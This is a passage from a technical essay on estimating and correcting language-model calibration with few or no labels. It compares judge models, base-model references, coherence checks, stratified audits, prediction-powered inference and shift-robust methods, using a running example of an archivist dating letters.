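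Labels from a separate language model acting as a judge worked much better. The judge never saw the answer key but agreed with it on 91% of attempts, and the resulting confidence ranked answers as well as ten-sample self-consistency. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the labels must come from a source independent of the model. But their results can't fully separate the effect of independence from that of accuracy, because the model's own labels did little harm where they were usually right. An archivist without labels doesn't know how often the majority date is right, so they can't tell whether using it as a label is nearly harmless or seriously misleading.

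Comparing the model with others can expose some repeated mistakes. MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* describes work by Hamidieh and colleagues, who measure how far a model's answer differs in meaning from the answers of a few models of similar size. They add this to a measure of how much the model's own answers vary. If the assistant's answer is always "1840s" but the answer from three other models is "1860s", the comparison suggests a great deal of uncertainty even though the assistant's own answers don't vary.

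The combined measure identified unreliable answers better than either part alone on ten tasks, including question answering, translation and maths. It often needed fewer queries than repeated sampling. Choosing other models trained by different companies worked better than the several complicated selection methods the researchers tried. Comparison between models was less effective on open-ended tasks, where good answers can differ in meaning.

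The sum of two uncertainty measures isn't a probability, so this method helps the archivist decide which dates to check but doesn't give the chance that each date is right. It also misses errors that the other models share, and Kohli's panel showed that models from different developers can share many such errors.

### Borrowing confidence from the base model

The reference is usually a base model, because further training often makes a model more accurate but less well calibrated. In temperature scaling, researchers ordinarily choose the temperature that makes a model's probabilities fit the labels best. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead choose the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

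Doing this on every question makes the post-trained model underconfident. Suppose it gives "before 1850" a probability of 90%, while its base model gives 30%. Raising the temperature can lower the 90% towards 50% but never below it, so the closest match to 30% is 50%, which requires an infinite temperature. A few such letters raise the temperature for the whole collection. The base model's 30% is also a poor guide, because the post-trained model is usually more accurate and is more likely to be right when the two disagree. Luo and colleagues state the infinite-temperature result for any number of options, but with three or more it can fail if the base model prefers an answer that the post-trained model ranks a close second.

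The remedy, DACA, fits the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer. On 57 subjects of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it reduced the average ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 23.7% to 8.6%. Temperature scaling with labels reached 9.7% but used only a few labelled questions per subject, so the comparison shows only that DACA can match temperature scaling with a small number of labels.

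The reference can also be a base model from another developer. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-4o's base model, so Luo and colleagues used three small ones from elsewhere. On medical exam questions, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 21.2% to between 7.0% and 8.0%, and it fell further when the reference was better calibrated.

DACA assumes that a temperature fitted on questions where the models agree also suits questions where they disagree. This may not hold, because the questions where they agree are probably easier. Post-trained models tend to be more overconfident on hard questions, so the archivist could get good confidence figures for ordinary letters but inflated ones for difficult letters.

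*BaseCal* works on short written answers as well as multiple choice. It gives the post-trained model's answer to the base model and averages the probabilities that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens. Another version uses less compute. It trains a linear map to approximate the base model's final activations from the post-trained model's, so the base model doesn't have to process every new answer. The table shows the ECE of the full version for Llama 3.1 8B.

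| Questions | Token probability | Stated confidence | *BaseCal* | Temperature fitted to labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.177 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.201 | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.357 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.269 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.360 | 0.296 | 0.091 |

Over three models and these five datasets, *BaseCal* reports an average ECE about 43% lower than that of the best label-free alternatives. On TriviaQA and MMLU, calibrating Llama with the base model worked nearly as well as calibrating it with labels. But on Natural Questions and SQuAD, the ECE was still between 0.21 and 0.32 for all three models, which is too high to take their confidence at face value. Larger models did better, at least on TriviaQA, where the ECE fell from 0.112 for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters to 0.044 for one with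 72 billion.

The version of *BaseCal* that uses less compute had the same average ECE when it was trained on one dataset and tested on another, while fitting a temperature to labels from the wrong dataset increased the ECE by about 0.09. Even with that increase, the published figures for Llama imply that the temperature had an average ECE of about 0.15 on the four sets of written questions, compared with 0.20 for this version of *BaseCal*. The increase therefore doesn't show that labels from another dataset are worse than no labels.

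### The smallest correction that fits the reference

*BaseCal* and the work of Luo and colleagues show that a base model often helps, but neither proves when it must help. Kong and colleagues prove this for any reference that is known to be calibrated. In their investment example, the main predictor gives a 10% chance of doubling in half of the cases and 70% in the other half, while the reference always gives 50%.

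If the reference is calibrated, half of the investments double. But the main predictor's average is 40%, so its figures can't both be right. Many pairs of figures would average 50%, and Kong and colleagues choose the pair closest to the original. With the Brier score as the measure of distance, this means finding *a* and *b* that minimise

½(*a* − 0.1)² + ½(*b* − 0.7)², subject to ½*a* + ½*b* = 0.5

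The solution adds ten points to each, giving 20% and 80%. The reference corrects only the main predictor's average, and the gap between the two groups stays the same.

This improves the expected Brier score by exactly 0.01 whenever the true rates in the two groups average 50%, but the corrected forecasts may still be terrible. If the true rates are 20% and 80%, the score falls from 0.17 to 0.16. If they are 90% and 10%, the main predictor has ranked the groups in the wrong order, and the score falls from 0.59 to 0.58.

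Kong and colleagues call two predictors mutually calibrated if both would be calibrated under some possible set of outcomes. Their general theorem assumes that the reference is calibrated and that we know from unlabelled questions how often each pair of predictions occurs. Then a correction that can improve the expected score and can never worsen it exists if and only if the predictors are not mutually calibrated. The guaranteed gain is at least the distance between the original predictions and the nearest ones compatible with the reference. In the example, that distance is the mean squared change, 0.1² = 0.01.

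The method can't correct the main predictor when the two predictors are compatible. If the main predictor gave 30% and 70%, its average would match the reference's 50%, so the method would make no correction. The 30% and 70% could still be wrong, since the true rates could be 60% and 40%.

Kong and colleagues tested the method on post-trained models with about 8 billion parameters, using their base versions as references. The method reduced the ECE by more than 40% on common multiple-choice benchmarks and left accuracy almost unchanged. It needs the reference only while learning the correction. The table shows the ECE on MMLU-Redux, a revised set of exam questions.

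| Model | Base model | Post-trained model | DACA | Kong and colleagues | Temperature fitted to labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.099 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.045 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.091 | 0.022 | 0.045 |

Which label-free method works better depends on the model. DACA did much better on Llama, and Kong and colleagues' method did better on the other two. Llama's base model had the lowest ECE of the three but helped their method least. Kong and colleagues attribute this to its unusually large share of low-confidence answers. So a reference model can be well calibrated and still contain too little information to correct another model.

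The method is also hard to use outside multiple-choice questions because it has to account for every combination of predictions the two models can make, and open-ended answers allow too many.

### How to know that the reference is calibrated

The theorem reduces the question of whether the assistant is calibrated to whether the reference is. If the assistant and the reference contradict each other, at least one of them is miscalibrated, but their predictions alone don't show which.

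If the archivist trusts the wrong one, the correction can make the predictions worse, as the investment example shows. Suppose the share of investments that double is really *m* instead of 50%. Changing 10% and 70% to 20% and 80% then improves the Brier score by 0.2*m* − 0.09. The score improves by 0.01 if *m* is 50%, stays the same if it is 45%, and worsens by 0.01 if it is 40%, as the main predictor's average implied. In this example, the correction helps only if the reference's estimate of *m* is closer to the truth than the main predictor's.

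Kong and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If the reference is imperfect, the improvement is at least

*A* − *B*√*ε*

where *A* is the gain promised for a perfect reference, *ε* is the reference's calibration error and *B* depends on how much the correction changes the predictions. Calculating *ε* requires labels, so the formula describes the risk without telling the archivist how large it is.

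Kong and colleagues' results give some support for this. Base models were better calibrated than their post-trained versions in all six main comparisons, but the size of the base models' error varied. Ministral's base model, for example, had an ECE of 0.053 on MMLU-Redux and 0.135 on common-sense questions.

The evidence for using a base model's confidence is weaker for models that reason before answering. Zollo and colleagues found that confidence derived from base models was poorly calibrated for the nine reasoning models they tested. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that step-by-step reasoning harms base models' calibration. *BaseCal* does not test complex reasoning or long answers. An archivist whose assistant works through several pages of evidence before dating a letter therefore has little reason to trust the base model's probabilities.

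Some references are calibrated by design. If someone shuffles the four options of every question at random, each position holds the right answer a quarter of the time, so a predictor that always gives each option 25% is calibrated. Kong and colleagues tried this reference, and it reduced ECE much less than the base models did. A constant prediction constrains only the average, and here it doesn't distinguish hard questions from easy ones. The archivist could likewise use a constant reference based on a known fact, such as the share of letters from each decade in the donor's inventory, which is easy to justify but corrects little. A base model could correct much more, but the archivist has to trust that its calibration holds for old letters.

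Kong and colleagues suggest checking a small labelled sample when there is no good reason to trust a reference. The labels would be used to help choose the reference, not to calculate the correction. Without labels, the method can be trusted only as far as the assumption that the reference is calibrated.

### Checking the laws of probability

A model can also contradict itself, and finding these contradictions doesn't require a second model. A set of probabilities is *coherent* if it obeys the laws of probability, which hold whatever the true answers are. The archivist can test for coherence by asking the assistant related questions in separate conversations, so that it can't adjust one figure to match another.

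| Law | Questions about one letter | Incoherent figures |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | Is it from before 1850? Is it from 1850 or later? | 60% and 60% |
| A narrower claim can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it | Is it from the 1840s? Is it from 1800 to 1849? | 50% and 40% |
| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | Is the writer a merchant? If so, is it from the 1840s? Are both true? | 50%, 60% and 45% |

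The third figure in the last row should be 30%. These checks extend the earlier test, which asked about the 1840s and the 1850s separately.

A gambler could exploit such contradictions. If the assistant would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar when the letter is from before 1850, and the same for one worth a dollar when it isn't, the gambler can sell it both for $1.20, pay out one dollar and keep 20 cents whatever the date. Kong and colleagues show that a gambler can similarly exploit two predictors that are not mutually calibrated. In their example, someone who bets against both can make an average profit of almost 10 cents on one-dollar contracts, whichever investments double.

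The repair is also similar. The coherent figures closest to 60% and 60% are 50% and 50%. Whether the letter is early or late, one of the original figures has a Brier score of 0.16 and the other 0.36, for an average of 0.26. The repaired figures each score 0.25, so the repair improves the average by 0.01 in either case. Kong and colleagues mention that Mohri and colleagues (2025) use this kind of projection to make a model's answers to different wordings of a question more coherent.

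This calculation also shows that a large contradiction proves the forecasts are poor, while a small one proves very little about their accuracy. If the two probabilities add up to 1 + *d*, repairing them improves the average Brier score by *d*²/4. For 60% and 60%, *d* is 0.2 and the gain is only 0.01. For 90% and 90%, *d* is 0.8 and the gain is 0.16, because the original forecasts score 0.41 whatever the outcome and the repaired ones score 0.25.

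The absence of contradictions proves even less. Although incoherence sets a minimum on the Brier score, coherence doesn't limit how high the score can go. An assistant that gives 99% to "before 1850" and 1% to "1850 or later" is coherent, but if the letter is from 1862, its Brier score is 0.98. An assistant that gives 50% to both is also coherent, and it scores 0.25 whatever the letter's date.

Models that often contradict themselves might still tend to make worse forecasts, since careless reading could cause both faults. If so, the archivist could compare two assistants by counting their contradictions. But the strength of that link can vary with the kind of question, and measuring it requires labels. The link could also disappear if developers trained models to be coherent, because a model can learn to make its probabilities add up without learning anything about old letters.

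A model's answers can obey the laws of probability and still be wrong, because those laws only constrain how the answers relate to one another. Suppose an assistant answers every question about a letter's date as if the letter were 20 years older than it is. Its probabilities could still add up correctly, and it could avoid ever rating a narrower claim as more likely than a broader one. It would then pass every check in the table while misdating most of the archive.

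## Checking a label-free estimate with a few labels

Without labels, a well-calibrated model can look the same as a badly calibrated one. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves how much error this can cause in an estimate of calibration error. For example, if the same answers and confidences could come from a perfectly calibrated model or from one with a calibration error of 40 points, any label-free estimate must be at least 20 points off in one of the two cases. A sound assumption may rule out one of the cases, and a small labelled sample can test that assumption.

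### How many labels it takes

Suppose the archivist labels *n* randomly chosen answers that all have the same confidence, and a share *a* of them is right. The 95% interval for the group's accuracy is approximately

*a* ± 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

With 100 labels and 80% of the answers correct, the standard error is 0.04, so the interval extends about 8 points either way. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many labels.

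| Labels in the group | 95% interval if 80% are right |
|---|---|
| 25 | 64% to 96% |
| 100 | 72% to 88% |
| 400 | 76% to 84% |
| 1,600 | 78% to 82% |

The number of labels needed grows with the number of groups and depends little on the size of the archive. An archivist who wants this precision at each of five confidence levels needs five times as many.

The formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. If all 100 answers are right, it gives an interval with no width at all. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests the Wilson interval for such cases:

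( *a* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 100 right answers out of 100, it runs from 96% to 100%, so up to 4% of the group could still be wrong.

Estimating expected calibration error (ECE) takes more labels than estimating accuracy. For confidences that vary continuously, Wang proves that the smallest calibration error that can be reliably measured shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving it takes eight times as many. For an exam set of 14,042 questions, Wang puts this limit at about 0.028, compared with about 0.006 for accuracy. These figures are rough because they leave out an unknown constant. Choosing which confidence levels to label helps. With 2,000 labels chosen this way, the estimates for three models were off by less than 0.01.

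Comparing the calibration of two models can also take hundreds of labels. Kong and colleagues counted how many an evaluator would need to confirm that a base model is better calibrated than its post-trained version. They required the base model to have the lower ECE in at least 97.5% of random samples. One comparison needed about 750 labels to meet this requirement.

### An audit of unanimous answers

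Suppose three agents each dated 80% of an earlier set of letters correctly. If their errors are independent, their unanimous answers should be right 98.5% of the time. The archivist picks 100 unanimous answers at random and asks a historian to date those letters without seeing the agents' answers. The agents are right on 83. The Wilson interval runs from 74% to 89%, far below the prediction. If the errors were independent, we would expect one or two among the 100 answers, and the chance of 17 or more would be less than one in a billion.

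The prediction also assumed that each agent is still right 80% of the time, so the archivist should check whether that assumption was wrong. Independent agents that were each right only 63% of the time would also get 83% of their unanimous answers right, but they would be unanimous on only 30% of the letters. If the agents are unanimous on 86% of the archive, lower reliability can't explain the result, and the archivist can reject independence.

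Even 20 labels would often reveal a failure this large. Two or more errors among 20 unanimous answers would occur about 4% of the time if the agents were independent, but 89% of the time if 15% of the letters fooled every agent. Smaller failures are harder to detect: if unanimous answers were right 95% of the time, a comparable test with 100 labels would reject the prediction only a little more than half the time. Passing the test doesn't prove independence. With 98 of 100 answers right, the interval for accuracy runs from 93% to 99%, so the error rate could still be more than four times the predicted 1.5%.

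Wrong labels can also make a model look overconfident when its answers are good. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, the automatic marking rejected "Hazell" because the key had "James Hazell", and the key gave the wrong number of Grand Slam titles for a tennis player. Correcting such cases raised one model's accuracy by four points and the other's by three. The archivist should have someone recheck the 17 errors and some of the answers marked right, since rechecking the errors alone could raise the score but never lower it. If four of the 17 were marking mistakes, the interval would be 79% to 92%, which still excludes 98.5%.

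### Sampling the answers that look safe

Labeling only the letters on which the agents disagree can be a good way to find errors, but it can give a very misleading estimate of accuracy. Suppose again that all three agents give the same wrong answer on 15% of 10,000 letters. The agents are unanimous on about 8,600 letters and wrong on 1,500 of them. They split on the other 1,400, where the majority is wrong only about 80 times. An archivist who checked only the split votes would find the majority right 94% of the time and miss about 95% of the errors.

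*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the range of accuracies still possible after such an audit. If the archivist labelled all the split votes and none of the unanimous ones, accuracy over the whole archive could be anywhere from 13% to 99%.

In a stratified sample, the archivist divides the answers into groups, draws a random sample from each, and weights each result by the group's share of the archive:

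estimated accuracy = Σ *w*ₖ*a*ₖ, with standard error √( Σ *w*ₖ² *a*ₖ(1 − *a*ₖ)/*n*ₖ )

Here *w*ₖ is the group's share of all answers, *a*ₖ is the accuracy in its sample and *n*ₖ is the number of labels. Suppose the majority is right on 83 of 100 unanimous letters and 94 of 100 split ones. The unweighted average is 88.5%, but it gives split letters half the weight even though they make up only 14% of the archive. The weighted estimate is 0.86 × 83% + 0.14 × 94% = 84.5%, give or take 6.4 points. Dividing the 200 labels in proportion to group size, with 172 for unanimous letters and 28 for split ones, would narrow the margin to about 5 points.

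The same method works with groups based on stated confidence, even if the confidence is badly calibrated, because the archivist uses it only to sort the answers. Choi and colleagues simulated 5,000 audits of GPT-5.5 on a set of difficult exam questions. With 200 labels, the typical error in estimated accuracy was 4.56 points when every confidence group got the same number of labels and 2.46 points when larger groups got more. A simple random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points. Equal allocation did worse than this because most answers fell into a few large groups, which got too few labels. Equal allocation can still be better for checking calibration in each group.

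### Combining labels with unlabelled answers

A small sample may contain unusually easy letters. *Prediction-powered inference* corrects for this using predictions for the whole archive. Suppose the assistant's confidence averages 90% over 10,000 letters. On 100 randomly chosen labelled letters, it averages 92%, and 82 of the dates are right. The confidence is 10 points too high on the sample, so the estimated accuracy for the archive is 90 − 10 = 80%.

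*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general formula with a weight *λ* on the predictions:

estimated accuracy = *λ* × (mean confidence on unlabelled letters) + mean of (*z* − *λc*) on labelled letters

As before, *c* is the confidence and *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If *λ* is 0, the formula uses only the labels. For any fixed *λ*, the estimate is right on average even if the confidence is biased. Without the correction, intervals based on predictions missed the true value in every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023).

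The number of labels this saves depends on *r*, the correlation between confidence and correctness. With the best *λ* and a very large number of unlabelled letters, the variance is multiplied by 1 − *r*², so a correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the labels. For the 100 postmarked letters, where the assistant gave confidences of 90% and 60%, *r*² is about 0.025, so the saving would be less than 3%. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) finds that first recalibrating badly calibrated predictions on the labelled sample can help.

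Using a language model as a judge doesn't guarantee a saving either. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compared judges' scores with workers' ratings, adding the judges' predictions typically left the estimates as variable as before and made the intervals wider. Another approach uses human labels to measure how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers, then corrects the share it accepts:

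accuracy = (share accepted − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

If a judge accepts 95% of right dates, 50% of wrong ones and 86% of all dates, the estimated accuracy is (0.86 − 0.50)/(0.95 − 0.50) = 0.36/0.45 = 80%. Dividing by 0.45 more than doubles any error in the share accepted. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairs of judge and judged model on text questions, and in only six pairs did the judge reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it as the judge would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

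Prediction-powered inference works for averages such as accuracy and the Brier score. ECE takes the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so the correction can't be applied directly, and no version for ECE appears to have been published. The closest work is *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), which calibrates a prediction rule so that its error rate stays below a chosen limit. The limit holds even if the predicted labels are poor, but the unlabelled data may then not reduce the number of labels needed.

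### Estimating ECE from several classifiers

*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating ECE. The method resembles Dawid and Skene's model but uses each classifier's full probabilities and doesn't assume independent errors. It uses expectation maximisation, with the known labels held fixed, to estimate the joint distribution of the classifiers' scores for each true answer. It then draws possible labels for the unlabelled items, calculates the ECE with each draw and averages the results.

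Shanmugam and colleagues tested the method on five tasks: making three predictions from hospital records, detecting toxic comments and predicting a chemical property. They combined 20, 50 or 100 labels with 1,000 unlabelled items. The table shows the estimates' average error across the tasks, in percentage points.

| Labels | Accuracy, labels alone | Accuracy, with unlabelled items | ECE, labels alone | ECE, with unlabelled items |
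|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.9 | 1.5 | 10.9 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 1.8 |

The gain is largest for ECE, because spreading 20 labels over several bins leaves very few in each. With 20 labels, AutoEval, which applies prediction-powered inference to model evaluation, estimated accuracy with an average error of 5.3 points, barely better than labels alone. Dawid and Skene's model did worse than labels alone, with an average error of 7.5 points.

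However, additional labels hardly improved the combined method, which suggests that its remaining error comes from its model of the scores. Estimates from labels alone keep improving as more labels are added. With 100 labels, they were better than the combined method's estimates of both accuracy and ECE on the chemical task and on a separate news task that included a prompted Llama model.

Shared errors may still be a problem. The three worst-calibrated toxicity classifiers had true ECEs of about 10 points, but the method's average estimates were between 6 and 7. A few labeled examples may not include any that all the classifiers get wrong with high confidence. Most of the tests used ordinary classifiers that choose from a fixed list of answers, so they are limited evidence about language models that write their own.

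### Using labels from another set of questions

Sometimes the archivist has labels only for a different collection. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for this case called *average thresholded confidence* (ATC). ATC sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled answers above it equals the share that are correct. Suppose the assistant dates 80% of the labelled business letters correctly, and 80% of all its dates for those letters have a token probability above 0.7. The threshold is then 0.7. If only 65% of its dates for the unlabelled family letters are above 0.7, ATC estimates its accuracy on the family letters at 65%.

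ATC assumes that this match between accuracy and the share above the threshold still holds when the collection changes. On product reviews, its average error was 1.6 points, compared with 17.9 for treating disagreement as the error rate. On image sets containing kinds of objects missing from the labelled data, its error was between 7 and 18 points. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, also found that ATC tracked accuracy well on some image sets and less well on others. ATC is also awkward to use with stated confidence, which often takes only a few values. The assistant was right on 69 of the 100 postmarked letters, but the number above a threshold can only be 0, 60 or 100.

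Garg and colleagues prove that no such method works for every kind of change. Suppose an assistant decides whether letters date from before 1850. In a labelled collection with 100 early and 100 late letters, it recognises 90 of the early ones and 60 of the late ones. In a new collection, it says "early" for 80% of the letters. The archivist could make either of two assumptions about what changed:

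- Each answer is as trustworthy as before. "Early" was right 90 times out of 130 and "late" 60 times out of 70, so the estimated accuracy is 0.8 × 69% + 0.2 × 86% = 73%.
- The collection has a different share of early letters, but the assistant still recognises 90% of early letters and 60% of late ones. It would say "early" 80% of the time if 80% of the letters were early, so the estimated accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%.

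The unlabelled answers fit both assumptions. The first is a simple case of *covariate shift*, where the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each true answer for a given input doesn't. The second is *label shift*, where the mix of true answers changes but letters from any given period look the same as before.

*Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* assumes label shift. It estimates how much more or less common each true answer has become and reweights the labelled data to match. In the example, each early letter would count 1.6 times and each late one 0.4 times. The accuracy of "early" answers then rises from 69% to 90%, so a confidence of 69% that was calibrated on the old collection is 21 points too low on the new one.

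When the researchers tested this on product reviews, changing the mix of ratings raised one model's calibration error from 0.92 to 2.27 on their scale. The method estimated the new error at 2.02. But they created the change by resampling the ratings, so the assumption held by design. Estimates were least accurate with 1,000 items, the smallest sample they tried.

Labels from other collections can also correct the disagreement rate. In *Effective Proxy for Human Labeling*, Du, Advani and colleagues (2023) trained several copies of a model to extract key phrases in ten languages. They fitted a straight line relating the copies' agreement to their accuracy score in nine languages, then used it to predict the score in the tenth. The average error was 2.5 points for one type of model, but for a GPT-3 model in Japanese, the line predicted 45 and the true score was 16.

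Confidence predictors trained on labels can also fail when the questions change. In *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026), average token log-probability, which needs no labels, did much better than trained predictors on new kinds of questions. The label-free correction by Zollo and colleagues still lowered ECE, from 0.14 for uncorrected token probabilities to 0.08, when they prepared it on maths problems in some languages and tested it in others.

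### A checklist for the whole process

The choice of method depends mainly on which assumption the archivist can defend. A few labels from the new collection can test each one.

| Label-free method | What it assumes | What to check with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability from agreement | Agents err independently | Whether unanimous answers are right as often as predicted |
| Self-consistency as confidence | The model rarely repeats the same mistake | Accuracy of answers that were the same in every attempt |
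| Correction from a base model | The base model is calibrated on these questions | The base model's confidence against its accuracy |
| ATC | The old threshold still matches accuracy | Accuracy on the new questions against the estimate |
| Reweighting for label shift | Items with the same true answer look the same as before | Accuracy for each true answer, in both collections |

1. State the task: estimating accuracy, measuring calibration error, correcting confidence or finding wrong answers. Decide how large an error would change what happens next, because this determines how many labels the audit needs.
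2. Choose the confidence signal, then fix the model version, prompt and scale. To find wrong answers, choose a signal that ranks well. To apply a cost threshold, choose one whose figures can be calibrated.
3. Choose a method whose assumption fits what is known about the models and questions. If the agents learned from the same sources, don't assume independence.
4. Test the assumption where its failure would be hardest to see. Write down the predicted accuracy of unanimous or highly confident answers before anyone labels them, then check at least 20, or 100 if a small failure would matter.
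5. Audit the final figures with a random sample from every group, weight the results back to the whole and report the interval. Use labels that played no part in choosing or fitting a correction.
6. Repeat the audit when the model, the prompt or the kind of question changes. For gradual changes, Wang divides the largest tolerable error by the rate of drift. If calibration drifts by one point a month and the archivist can tolerate five, the audit is good for five months.
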